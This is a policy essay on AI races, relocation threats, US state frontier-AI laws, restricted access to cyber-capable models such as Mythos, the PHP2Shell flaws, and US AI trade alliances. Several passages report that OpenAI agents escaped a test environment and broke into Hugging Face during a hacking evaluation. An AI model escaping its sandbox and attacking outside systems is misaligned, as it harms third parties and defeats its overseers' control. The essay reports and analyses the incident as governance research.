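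In theory, competing AI companies can avoid a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking companies that each choose a speed between a complete pause and a full race, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge. Two evenly matched companies will both pause without government intervention if they are only slightly past the safe level, but they will race if they are far beyond it. Pausing is easier to sustain when safety research is fast, the danger is high and the companies are patient. The paper suggests the same reasoning might apply to competition between the United States and China.

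*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe kind more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. The experiment was an artificial game and didn't test ministers or chief executives, but if the pattern carries over, the countries that trail face the most pressure to compromise on safety. Canada's turn from AI regulation towards economic growth in 2025 fits that prediction, although its earlier bill had already failed for other reasons.

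### What companies say about location

Britain is a good test of whether light rules attract AI investment. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how British governments promoted a "pro-innovation" approach after Britain left the European Union. They told existing regulators to act with a light touch and left frontier model development unregulated. A new government promised in 2024 to regulate it but had not done so a year later.

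OpenAI nevertheless paused its British data-centre project, Stargate UK, in April 2026. It said it would proceed when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The project was to start with about 8,000 Nvidia chips and might have grown to 31,000.

The claim about energy is easier to check than the one about regulation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026), British industry pays more than four times as much for electricity as American industry. A data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, but a grid connection takes three to eight years. According to the same article, OpenAI's complaint about regulation was that Britain had not decided whether developers may train models on copyrighted work without permission. OpenAI was also preparing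 to sell shares to the public and had reasons to cut spending in any country.

This is one project, and companies choose their public explanations carefully. Still, Britain had no frontier safety law, and that was not enough to keep OpenAI's project going.

In the United States, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) reported in January that OpenAI would pay for power infrastructure so that its data centres would not raise local electricity bills. Microsoft had made a similar promise. Both companies were apparently more worried about losing local consent than about the added expense.

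### Threats to leave California

The best evidence that companies use the threat of relocation comes from California. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of large models to take precautions against catastrophe and created a state board to oversee them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author that it would lead engineers and entrepreneurs "to leave the state in search of greater opportunity elsewhere" (Michigan Public, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He had said during the summer that he wanted to protect California's position as a leader in AI, and had pointed out that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies were there (ABC News, *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*).

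Technology companies continued to press California's politicians the following year. Wong (2025), in *State Yields on AI Laws*, reported that the companies threatened to leave the state unless politicians abandoned restrictive AI rules, and that some politicians weakened or dropped their proposals. Activists thought the threats had worked. Newsom vetoed a bill to make companion chatbots safer for children. PYMNTS reported that he also vetoed a bill requiring employers to tell workers before using automated systems to hire or promote them.

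Neither of those two bills dealt with frontier models, and a veto can follow a threat without being caused by it. Newsom also faced pressure from the federal government, which wanted to withhold money from states with heavy AI regulation. That pressure would exist even if no other state offered developers weaker rules.

AI companies have threatened to leave much more often than they have left. In September 2025, OpenAI's leaders discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the company's plan to become a for-profit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*, but a spokesperson said there were no concrete plans. Abiri cites Sam Altman's warning in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the European Union. The company stayed after the Union passed its AI Act. Some companies have delayed products in Europe, which hurts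 Europeans but is different from moving a laboratory.

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a frontier AI law with no oversight board, despite OpenAI's opposition. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that governors across the country similarly blocked broad AI bills as too onerous for the industry, and legislators returned with narrower ones. This looks like the drag that Vogel and Kagan describe, because the rules became stricter but were probably weaker than they would have been if nobody had feared losing the industry.

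### The stricter turn of 2026

According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws on frontier models by the autumn of 2026. New York and Illinois copied much of California's law, and Illinois added audits. This suggests that states were not mainly undercutting each other, since both could have tried to attract developers with looser rules than California's.

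Some companies also changed their position. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, but California's SB 53 did not require anyone to report the incident. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

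In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's response went further than OpenAI's. Anthropic proposed letting California's attorney general ask a court to stop a model's release, internal use or further development. It also wanted companies to pay for auditors through a state-run fund, which would remove the incentive auditors have under Illinois's law to please the developers that hire them. OpenAI supported shutdown controls and auditors working inside companies, but not court orders to block risky models.

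Companies can have selfish reasons to support regulation. A developer that already publishes risk reports loses little if the law requires them, while a competitor that doesn't has to start. When companies that benefit from a rule ally with people campaigning for it, Vogel and Kagan call them a coalition of "Baptists and bootleggers", after the two groups that gained from bans on selling alcohol. OpenAI also had a damaged reputation to repair. Whatever their motives, these companies were asking their home state for stricter rules, whereas in a race to the bottom they would be expected to ask for looser ones.

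The federal restrictions of June 2026 also suggest that the US government does not fear losing its AI developers, since it took their newest products off the market. It can do this because these companies depend on American staff, chips and customers. The encyclopedia entry *Race to the bottom* reports the political scientist Daniel Drezner's objection that the theory assumes no state's economy is large enough to give it bargaining power over global capital. The US economy is large enough, but Canada and the Emirates have much less of that power, so American strictness is poor evidence that they could be equally strict without losing investment.

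### Competition over power, permits and chips

The evidence of competition for data centres is far stronger. The Gulf states try to attract them with capital, cheap energy and, in Saudi Arabia, a draft law on data embassies, and Britain created AI Growth Zones. These offers affect where companies build, but they don't exempt anyone from testing a frontier model.

Vogel and Kagan summarise a theory by Debora Spar and David Yoffie about when companies lead countries to weaken their rules. This is most likely when the companies' products or main inputs are similar everywhere, differences between countries are large, and companies can move cheaply without leaving much investment behind. A planned data centre comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. It uses the same chips in Texas as in Abu Dhabi, electricity can cost several times more in one country than in another, and the company has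 little to abandon before construction starts. Once the centre is built, its owner has billions of dollars invested in one place. A research laboratory is harder to move at any time because it depends on people who have homes and other job offers nearby.

Washington controls the supply of chips, so a Gulf host that wants them has to satisfy American security demands, such as cutting ties with China, and lax rules could lose it investment. The United States came closest to lowering a standard with its July 2026 rule on chip exports, which relaxed a safeguard for the Emirates, a partner that had offered money, among other things. But the safeguard concerned who may use the chips, and relaxing it did not weaken any rule on how developers test or release models.

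Canada and the Gulf states have no frontier safety law to weaken. The simpler explanation is that a country with no frontier developer gets little protection from regulating how its own companies train models, because most of the danger comes from models trained elsewhere. Another possibility is that competition already keeps their standards as low as they can go. Vogel and Kagan report one scholar's suspicion that rapidly industrialising countries are "stuck" in that position on pollution because they fear each other's competition.

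Complying with existing safety rules also costs too little to make avoiding them worthwhile. California's largest fine is tiny compared with the billions of dollars a large data centre costs. Even counting staff and audits, a developer would save far more by finding cheaper electricity than by avoiding SB 53. Anthropic's proposal would change that, since a court order that stopped a leading model for several months could cost its developer more than any current fine. If California adopts it, companies will have a much stronger reason to carry out their threats, and other governments will have more to gain by offering weaker rules.

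## What happens elsewhere when a frontier model is released or restricted?

When a company releases a frontier model, both people in other countries and the attackers who may target them gain a useful tool, and both have to wait if a company or government restricts it. Countries without frontier developers felt both effects in 2026, most clearly in cybersecurity. From April, Anthropic let only selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding software flaws. In October, researchers using OpenAI's models showed how to attack PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, and governments around the world had to repair their servers quickly.

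### Who received Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview could find "zero-days", flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, and write the code to exploit them. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the model could do this in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic thought an open release was too dangerous and set up Project Glasswing so that defenders could use the model first.

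Glasswing began with eleven outside partners, all American. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute could use it, but almost every other government had to wait.

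On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. By then the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic did not name the countries, but Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) repeats a Financial Times list of 14. Eight are European, and the others are Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. No country in Africa, Latin America or the Gulf appears, although at least two remain unnamed. If the list is right, the Emirates were not included despite their data centres. Even in India, which is on the list, only a small number of undisclosed organisations could use Claude Mythos, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's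 Mythos AI Model* (2026).

Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That rule is sensible when places are limited, but a country of 15 million people has no national system that large. Scanning widely used software such as Windows will not find the flaws in that country's own tax software or land registry.

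For most countries, this first restriction probably did more good than harm. When Apple or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw that Mythos found, every phone or server that installs the update becomes safer, including those in Nairobi. Organisations outside Glasswing could also use weaker tools, such as a code scanner that Anthropic built on its public models. But the arrangement could not last. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would need the most advanced defensive tools. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

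### How other governments reacted in June

The US order of 12 June took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market ten days after that expansion. Some early users kept access to the older Preview. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names two of them, Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, both American.

The British prime minister's office asked for an exemption and learned there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Commission took its case to the White House. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Bertuzzi's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

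ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, apparently lost an offer of access rather than a working service. The Next Web's article says the order cut the agency off, but a week earlier The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* described ENISA as still in talks about joining Glasswing. By September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and already had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Anthropic had promised the Mythos access three months earlier, and the agency still couldn't use a newer version, 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

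A group of American organisations was also the first to regain access to Mythos 5, after the US government approved this on 26 June. When the controls ended four days later, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its foreign partners, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

French politicians called for more support for Mistral. In Canada, whose government had gained access to Mythos only that month, Cohere's co-founder Aidan Gomez called the order a "massive wake-up call" (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*). Gomez's company sells an alternative to American models. More than 100 security experts from the United States and allied countries signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports this letter and a July action plan in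 which the Commission proposed more orderly access to advanced models. It also says that France's domestic intelligence agency is replacing Palantir, an American data-analysis company that does not develop frontier models, with a French supplier. The switch may be unrelated to the June order, but it reflects the same worry about American suppliers.

The order may have done little to improve safety. Anthropic says every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same attack demonstration that had alarmed officials. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result. If Anthropic is right, the order deprived foreign defenders of a tool without denying attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere.

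In *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, ranks the dangers for countries that import AI, starting with higher prices, then reduced supply when computing power is short, and finally a complete cut-off. He calls the last a nuclear option because it would damage the exporting country's credibility for a long time. The June order was a cut-off of this kind, though it covered only two models and lasted less than three weeks.

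### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP runs on web servers and builds the pages that visitors see. In 2024, researchers suspected a weakness in it but could not work out how to exploit it. Researchers with access to OpenAI's frontier models later found a way, according to the BBC reporter Joe Tidy, quoted in Tredger's (2026) *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*. The two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a vulnerable server without logging in. Details reportedly leaked before the flaws were due to be announced and fixed.

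Government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline on 21 October, and companies and governments rushed to install fixes the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Asian governments step up cyber defences after PHP flaw* (2026). Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, counted millions of attempted attacks. But German, Dutch and Japanese officials said on 22 October that none had worked so far, according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026). The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency.

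Some attacks did succeed later that month. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes a break-in at a European government body, where attackers reached password data and two-factor authentication secrets. The attackers showed signs of using AI agents. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries, and linked the hackers to China. Mass attacks had still not followed by late October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The true number of break-ins could be higher, because organisations can't report intrusions they don't detect.

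AI also did some good here. According to The News International's *PHP security vulnerability triggers millions of exploit attempts, Cloudflare warns* (2026), the flaws affect every version of PHP from 5.4 onwards. Version 5.4 came out in 2012, and a spy agency or criminal group might have found the flaws first and kept quiet. Once researchers found them, anyone who installed the fix was safer.

### Why the same flaw hurts some countries more

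A simple example shows why the speed of repair matters. Suppose attackers need 30 days after a flaw becomes public to build a working attack. A bank that installs the fix in 10 days is not at risk, while a ministry that takes 45 days is at risk for 15. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 5 days, the bank is at risk for 5 days and the ministry for 40.

AI can also speed up repairs. The German Marshall Fund reports that average repair times fell by roughly 47% in 2025 as AI scanning spread. If the ministry improved by that much, it would need about 24 days and would be at risk for about 19 of them, still longer than the original 15. These day counts are invented, but ENISA also warns that attackers are getting faster, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026). When details leak before a fix exists, as reportedly happened with PHP, even the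 bank can only wait or shut down its website.

Many organisations, including some in rich countries, are slow to install software fixes. In 2017, self-spreading malicious software disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide, although Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?*, by the security company Censys, found that only about 30% of the WordPress sites it studied ran a current PHP patch. The most common version was 7.4, which lost official support in November 2022. Arakas et al. (2026) found that many internet-connected systems run software that its makers no longer fix.

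Most PHP servers are in rich countries. Bitsight's *php Global Footprint* shows just over half of them in the United States, France and Germany. But a school or ministry in Senegal may rent its server in France, so a server's location doesn't show who depends on it.

Evidence on software repairs in poorer countries is thin and fairly old. *Observations on cyber threat activity and vulnerabilities*, by Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet for weak points, covers Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand. On 30 April 2023, more than 1,384 email servers there, nearly 1,000 of them in Indonesia, still had a flaw that attackers often used. For another set of known flaws, repairs seemed to have stopped.

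### Who investigates when a test goes wrong?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking skill, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent the harm.

Both companies are headquartered in the United States, although Hugging Face also has a large office in Paris. The best-known inquiries were American too. METR, a private research group that evaluates AI models, published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but it can't force a company to hand over records. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of weak safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

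If the agents had broken into a hospital in Nairobi instead, Kenya could have claimed authority because the damage occurred on its territory. Its police would have needed records and witnesses in California, which normally means asking the US government for help. They would also have had trouble deciding whom to charge, because computer-crime laws usually require that a person meant to break in, and in this case perhaps nobody did. Kenya could have tried to fine OpenAI for negligence if its law allowed, but collecting the fine would have been difficult if the company had no assets in Kenya. California has a much stronger position because OpenAI's headquarters, staff and records are there.

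### Who sees the test results first

Defenders can prepare for a new model only if they know what it can do. For the Mythos models, that knowledge spread slowly outwards from Anthropic and the US government:

| Who | What they got | When in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies, eleven launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Mythos Preview | From April |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview, which it tested and reported on publicly | April |
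| Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to global finance | The promise of a briefing | Mid-May |
| About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries | Mythos Preview, if they met security requirements | From 2 June |
| ENISA | Mythos 5, without version 5.1 | September |
| Governments with no access | Public test reports and Anthropic's own safety documents | From April |

Governments in the last row had some information, because Britain published its evaluation of how Mythos Preview performed in simulated cyberattacks. But a ministry can't tell from a published score which of its own systems the model could break into. Chatham House argues that most decision-makers outside the select group lack the data, tools and contacts to prepare for a crisis.

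The gap may widen. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and advance copies of its reports on attackers. It made no such promise to other governments in that announcement, although it hoped the arrangement might become a template for global coordination.

The US government's tests are classified. Reddy points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that even a developer has to take part to learn whether its model counts as dangerous enough for early review. Officials also help choose the trusted partners who get a model early, so a foreign power company may need the goodwill of a US official as well as the developer's for early access. Washington could keep the tests secret and still privately warn another government that its power grid is vulnerable.

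### Do adopters get the risks without the benefits?

In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht said that by default most countries without their own frontier models will "capture all the risk" and few of the possible benefits. Part of his reasoning is that attackers can steal models, jailbreak them or download open ones that are nearly as good. A country therefore faces the threat whether or not its government can buy the best models for defence.

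Leicht also expects small leads to grow. A company that gets a better model a few months early can design a better product, collect data on how it performs, and use the data to improve the next one before foreign rivals catch up. He admits that this depends on how fast the rest of the economy moves. If a new material takes two years to reach production, learning about it three months late makes little difference.

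The claim is too strong as a description of 2026. Clinicians at Penda Health in Nairobi made fewer errors with an American model, and most working-age people in the Emirates use generative AI. Countries outside Glasswing also got some of its benefits through ordinary software updates. Nobody seems to have compared the total gains with the losses from AI-assisted attacks, so the net effect on any one country is unknown. Leicht is also making a forecast, and these examples can't rule out that adopters will fall behind later.

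Leicht's argument is stronger on how the benefits and risks reach a country. To benefit, a country has to pay for AI services and train people to use them, and a foreign government can interrupt the supply. The risks arrive without any such effort. Most people in the Global South don't use generative AI yet, but their banks and ministries run PHP, which attackers can target. The poorest countries are therefore the most likely to fit Leicht's description, because they use AI least and have the fewest people to repair what attackers break.

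### Can better defences replace a say in release?

Some governments might reasonably decide that they don't need influence over American releases if their own defences are good enough. The PHP episode partly supports this view. The researchers used a model to expose the flaws, and administrators protected most websites by installing the fix or shutting servers down. A veto over one company's release would not have helped for long if Anthropic is right that its rivals will soon have similar models.

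Countries with good cyber defences still face considerable danger. ENISA gave EU members an average of 71.53 out of 100 in its 2026 index of cybersecurity capacity, and EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026) reports that capacity had improved while the threat remained "substantial". The EU has money, a shared agency and many skilled engineers. A country with a handful of government security staff can't expect to do as well, and may need much longer to restore service after an attack on its power grid.

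Poorer countries can copy or buy some protection. Automatic updates cost little, and a ministry can rent its website from a cloud company that installs fixes for it, though that may deepen its dependence on American firms. Shadowserver sends free reports on exposed systems to 201 national response teams covering 175 countries and territories, according to its own presentation. These warnings are valuable, but the unrepaired servers in South-East Asia suggest that often nobody acts on them.

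Richer countries have a selfish reason to help, because attackers can use a hijacked server in one country to reach victims in another. CircleID's *Africa's AI governance crisis is not a regulatory gap* argues that a state unable to detect attacks is a risk to the whole system, and that foreign partners should treat technical help as a shared obligation rather than aid. The same risk weakens the common argument that powerful models can be released because society will adapt. An American official may be right that American hospitals can cope with a new model, but we can infer very little from that about hospitals in Malawi.

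Advance notice could help those hospitals even if their government had no power to block the release. With a week's warning about the PHP flaws, a ministry with two good engineers could have planned repairs before the flaws became public, though a ministry with no engineers would have gained little. Without the warning, the two engineers would have had to choose between leaving patients' records at risk and taking the system offline.

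## How do trade deals and technology alliances carry rules abroad?

A government that wants American chips, early access to a model or lower tariffs usually has to sign something in return. Since late 2025 the United States has promoted its preferences on AI rules through a technology alliance called Pax Silica, an export programme that sells chips and models together, and a series of trade agreements. The alliance's texts are not binding, although it gets most of the attention. Some of the trade agreements are enforceable, and since 2020 one has limited what Mexico can demand of foreign software companies.

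### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. It began with a handful of countries and had 24 members by June 2026, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Members include Japan, South Korea, India, Britain, Israel, the Emirates and Qatar. The European Commission signed for the EU in June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, European Commission, 2026), and Italy joined in July. Canada and Mexico are not members, which critics consider a fault of the alliance, as Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

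Members sign the *Pax Silica Declaration*, a short text with no deadlines, budget or penalties. They "encourage efforts" to work together on everything from mineral refining to "frontier foundation models", and they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to protect sensitive technologies "from undue access, influence, or control". The declaration does not name China, but China is the obvious target.

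*《旧金山宣言》挡不住AI开放合作的大势* (张, 2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that Spain's Elcano Royal Institute read the declaration as a political signal rather than a new policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also sees a commercial purpose, describing the alliance as the front end of an effort to promote American technology. India signed at its own AI summit.

### From supply chains to regulation

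A second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* of 25 June 2026, introduced the subject of regulation. Its 35 signatories "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" and will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack", meaning the layers of an AI system from chips to applications. Governments could sign the statement without joining Pax Silica. Bahrain did so, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

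MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies "over strict regulations". This summary goes further than the text, which doesn't mention strict rules or call for repealing any. Kazakhstan already had an AI law when it signed, and its new Digital Code took effect 17 days later.

Similar language has since appeared in the US Commerce Department's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), a voluntary G20 pledge with a blank space for the signatory's name, which favours "sector-specific, risk-based approaches to AI deployment". California's frontier law would not fit that description, because it covers models based on the computing power used to train them, whatever sector they are used in. A company lobbying against a similar law in Seoul or Manama could remind ministers what they had signed, though the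 pledge would give the company no legal rights.

On 15 November Israel, the Emirates, Qatar and seven other governments, including the United States, signed the San Francisco Declaration. The three Middle Eastern states were already members of the alliance. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration added definitions of two categories of assets to protect. These are sensitive technology, including software and knowledge whose theft could give a hostile state a military or economic advantage, and critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. The signatories called for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect both, and proposed five working groups, including one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks".

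For the Gulf hosts, these definitions could eventually matter more than the June statement. If the working groups classify model weights as a sensitive technology, the Emirates will come under pressure to restrict who may store or copy weights in Abu Dhabi. But the declaration does not specify how its signatories will carry it out, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but the outlet could not establish how much of that Congress had approved or the department had spent.

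Members can also write rules themselves. In February, the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 proposed a system that would continuously track where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. Middle East AI News reports that G42 pitched it as a model for other Pax Silica countries. If Washington adopted the system, a chip buyer in Kazakhstan would have to accept checks designed by an Emirati company.

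### China's rival organisation and Kazakhstan's two memberships

On 16 July, 29 governments signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. China's partners in the launch came mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). According to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, Washington offers access to investment and shared controls, while Beijing offers models that anyone can download. Reuters reported in July that China was considering limits on foreign access to its leading models, which could narrow its offer.

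Kazakhstan joined both the American and Chinese initiatives. Its AI minister signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 25 June, and three weeks later President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi Jinping in Shanghai. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* (Bitabar, 2026) explains that the country can't build what it needs by itself. It depends most on American chips. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200s, and the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. Its two main Kazakh-language models are adapted from Meta's open weights, and an American developer plans a $10 billion data centre in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz. China supplies parts of several other layers of the AI stack.

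Kazakhstan has critical minerals to trade. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists them first among the country's advantages and says Kazakhstan wants to process them at home instead of exporting them raw. The government also expects investment, technology transfer and "innovation-friendly regulation" from the alliance.

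US officials objected to the double membership. In August, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement. The draft warned that membership of Pax Silica could not be combined with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. An American official also told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways".

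Reuters could not determine when the department planned to send the undated letter or whether its wording would change. On 22 October, Bitabar still counted Kazakhstan in both groups. In November, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova, 2026) still described two partnerships.

The draft never names China, and that omission worries other countries more than a plain ban on WAICO would. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that the wording is broad enough to cover projects unrelated to China. If Japan, South Korea and the EU trained a model together to depend less on American ones, an American official could call that "duplicative" too. The letter would also reach countries such as Bahrain, which signed the June statement but not the declaration whose obligations the letter describes.

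### What a buyer of the American package takes on

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, sells the layers of AI as a package. In April 2026, the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration asked groups of companies to propose packages (*American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*). Each package must include AI hardware, data storage, models, cybersecurity and applications, and must exclude Chinese companies and technology, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). The companies may get faster reviews of their export licences. US officials will offer the selected packages to foreign buyers as a "menu", according to the program's website.

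The department had received 78 applications by July, according to the International Trade Administration (2026). In November it chose the first 33 packages and said that, from 30 November, companies could submit proposals for particular foreign deals (Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026)). The programme is now called "American SI Exports", with "AI" replaced by the initials of Trump's term "super intelligence". One of the chosen groups includes the business software company Salesforce, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026).

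A ministry that buys a package takes on American rules through contracts, without signing a treaty. The executive order requires every package to comply with US export controls and end-user policies, so the buyer can expect limits on who can use the chips and where it can send them. Whether it may run a downloaded Chinese model on the same machines would depend on its contract and the terms of any licence.

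The larger commitment builds up over time. Suppose a health ministry buys chips, a hosted model and a records system from one group of companies. Three years later, its hospitals depend on software written for that model and its engineers know only that system, so replacing the model means rewriting the software and retraining the staff. If Washington objects to a new rule on medical AI, the ministry has much to lose by ignoring the objection, even though it never promised to consult anyone.

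The programme may change less than its publicity suggests. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the programme risks approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. In that case, the buyer would have faced most of the same conditions without it.

### Two ideas of sovereignty

The Trump administration presents all this as a way for other countries to gain control over their future. At India's AI summit in February, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, defined "real AI sovereignty" as "owning and using best-in-class technology" to benefit a country's people. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), buyers can keep sensitive data within their borders and build on the best systems available. The Commerce Department promised to include partner countries'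 own AI companies in the packages, and the Treasury announced a World Bank fund to help countries adopt AI. Kratsios urged poorer countries to use AI in health care, schools and farming, and told all governments to reject global governance of the technology.

This argument is partly right. A country that refused American chips on principle would probably have less AI without being any more independent. Kazakhstan has models in its own language because Meta published its model weights and Nvidia sold the country chips, and the US government can't take those models back.

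Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, is less sympathetic to countries that want their own technology. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that he called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and "synchronized mediocrity". Kratsios and Helberg think a country becomes sovereign by using very good tools. Many of their partners also want to be able to change suppliers or pass a law without asking first. The Emirati official Omran Sharaf told Axios that his country wanted "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners", which is compatible with both ideas.

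The timing of the June summit made Washington's case harder to believe. Thirteen days after a Commerce Department order cut every foreigner off from Anthropic's newest models, Helberg told the delegates that governments should not view AI mainly "through the lens of restriction". A State Department representative told The National that promoting American technology was compatible with protecting it. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, expected the order to push much of the world towards Chinese open-weight models, at least at the margin.

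There is also opposition inside partner countries. Tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields as the San Francisco Declaration was being signed, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026).

Critics say these arrangements narrow a country's freedom to regulate, but nobody has yet reported a government dropping an AI safety rule because of Pax Silica. Brookings is more concerned about what Washington might do to members that build AI capacity together. Washington could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use its security relationships as leverage or impose tariffs on semiconductors. The dependence is mutual for Europe, Japan and South Korea, which make equipment and memory chips that American companies need, but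 most adopter states have nothing comparable.

### The source-code clause

Critics have a stronger case under trade agreements, because a government that breaks one can face retaliation. Article 19.16 of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), part of its digital trade chapter and in force since July 2020, bars members from requiring "the transfer of, or access to, a source code of software" owned by a company from another member as a condition of selling or using that software. Source code is the text of a program as engineers write it. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in that code.

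The clause protects companies from governments that would copy their software or pass it to a local competitor, which was a common complaint about China. But a regulator or court can still demand code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", provided it keeps the code confidential.

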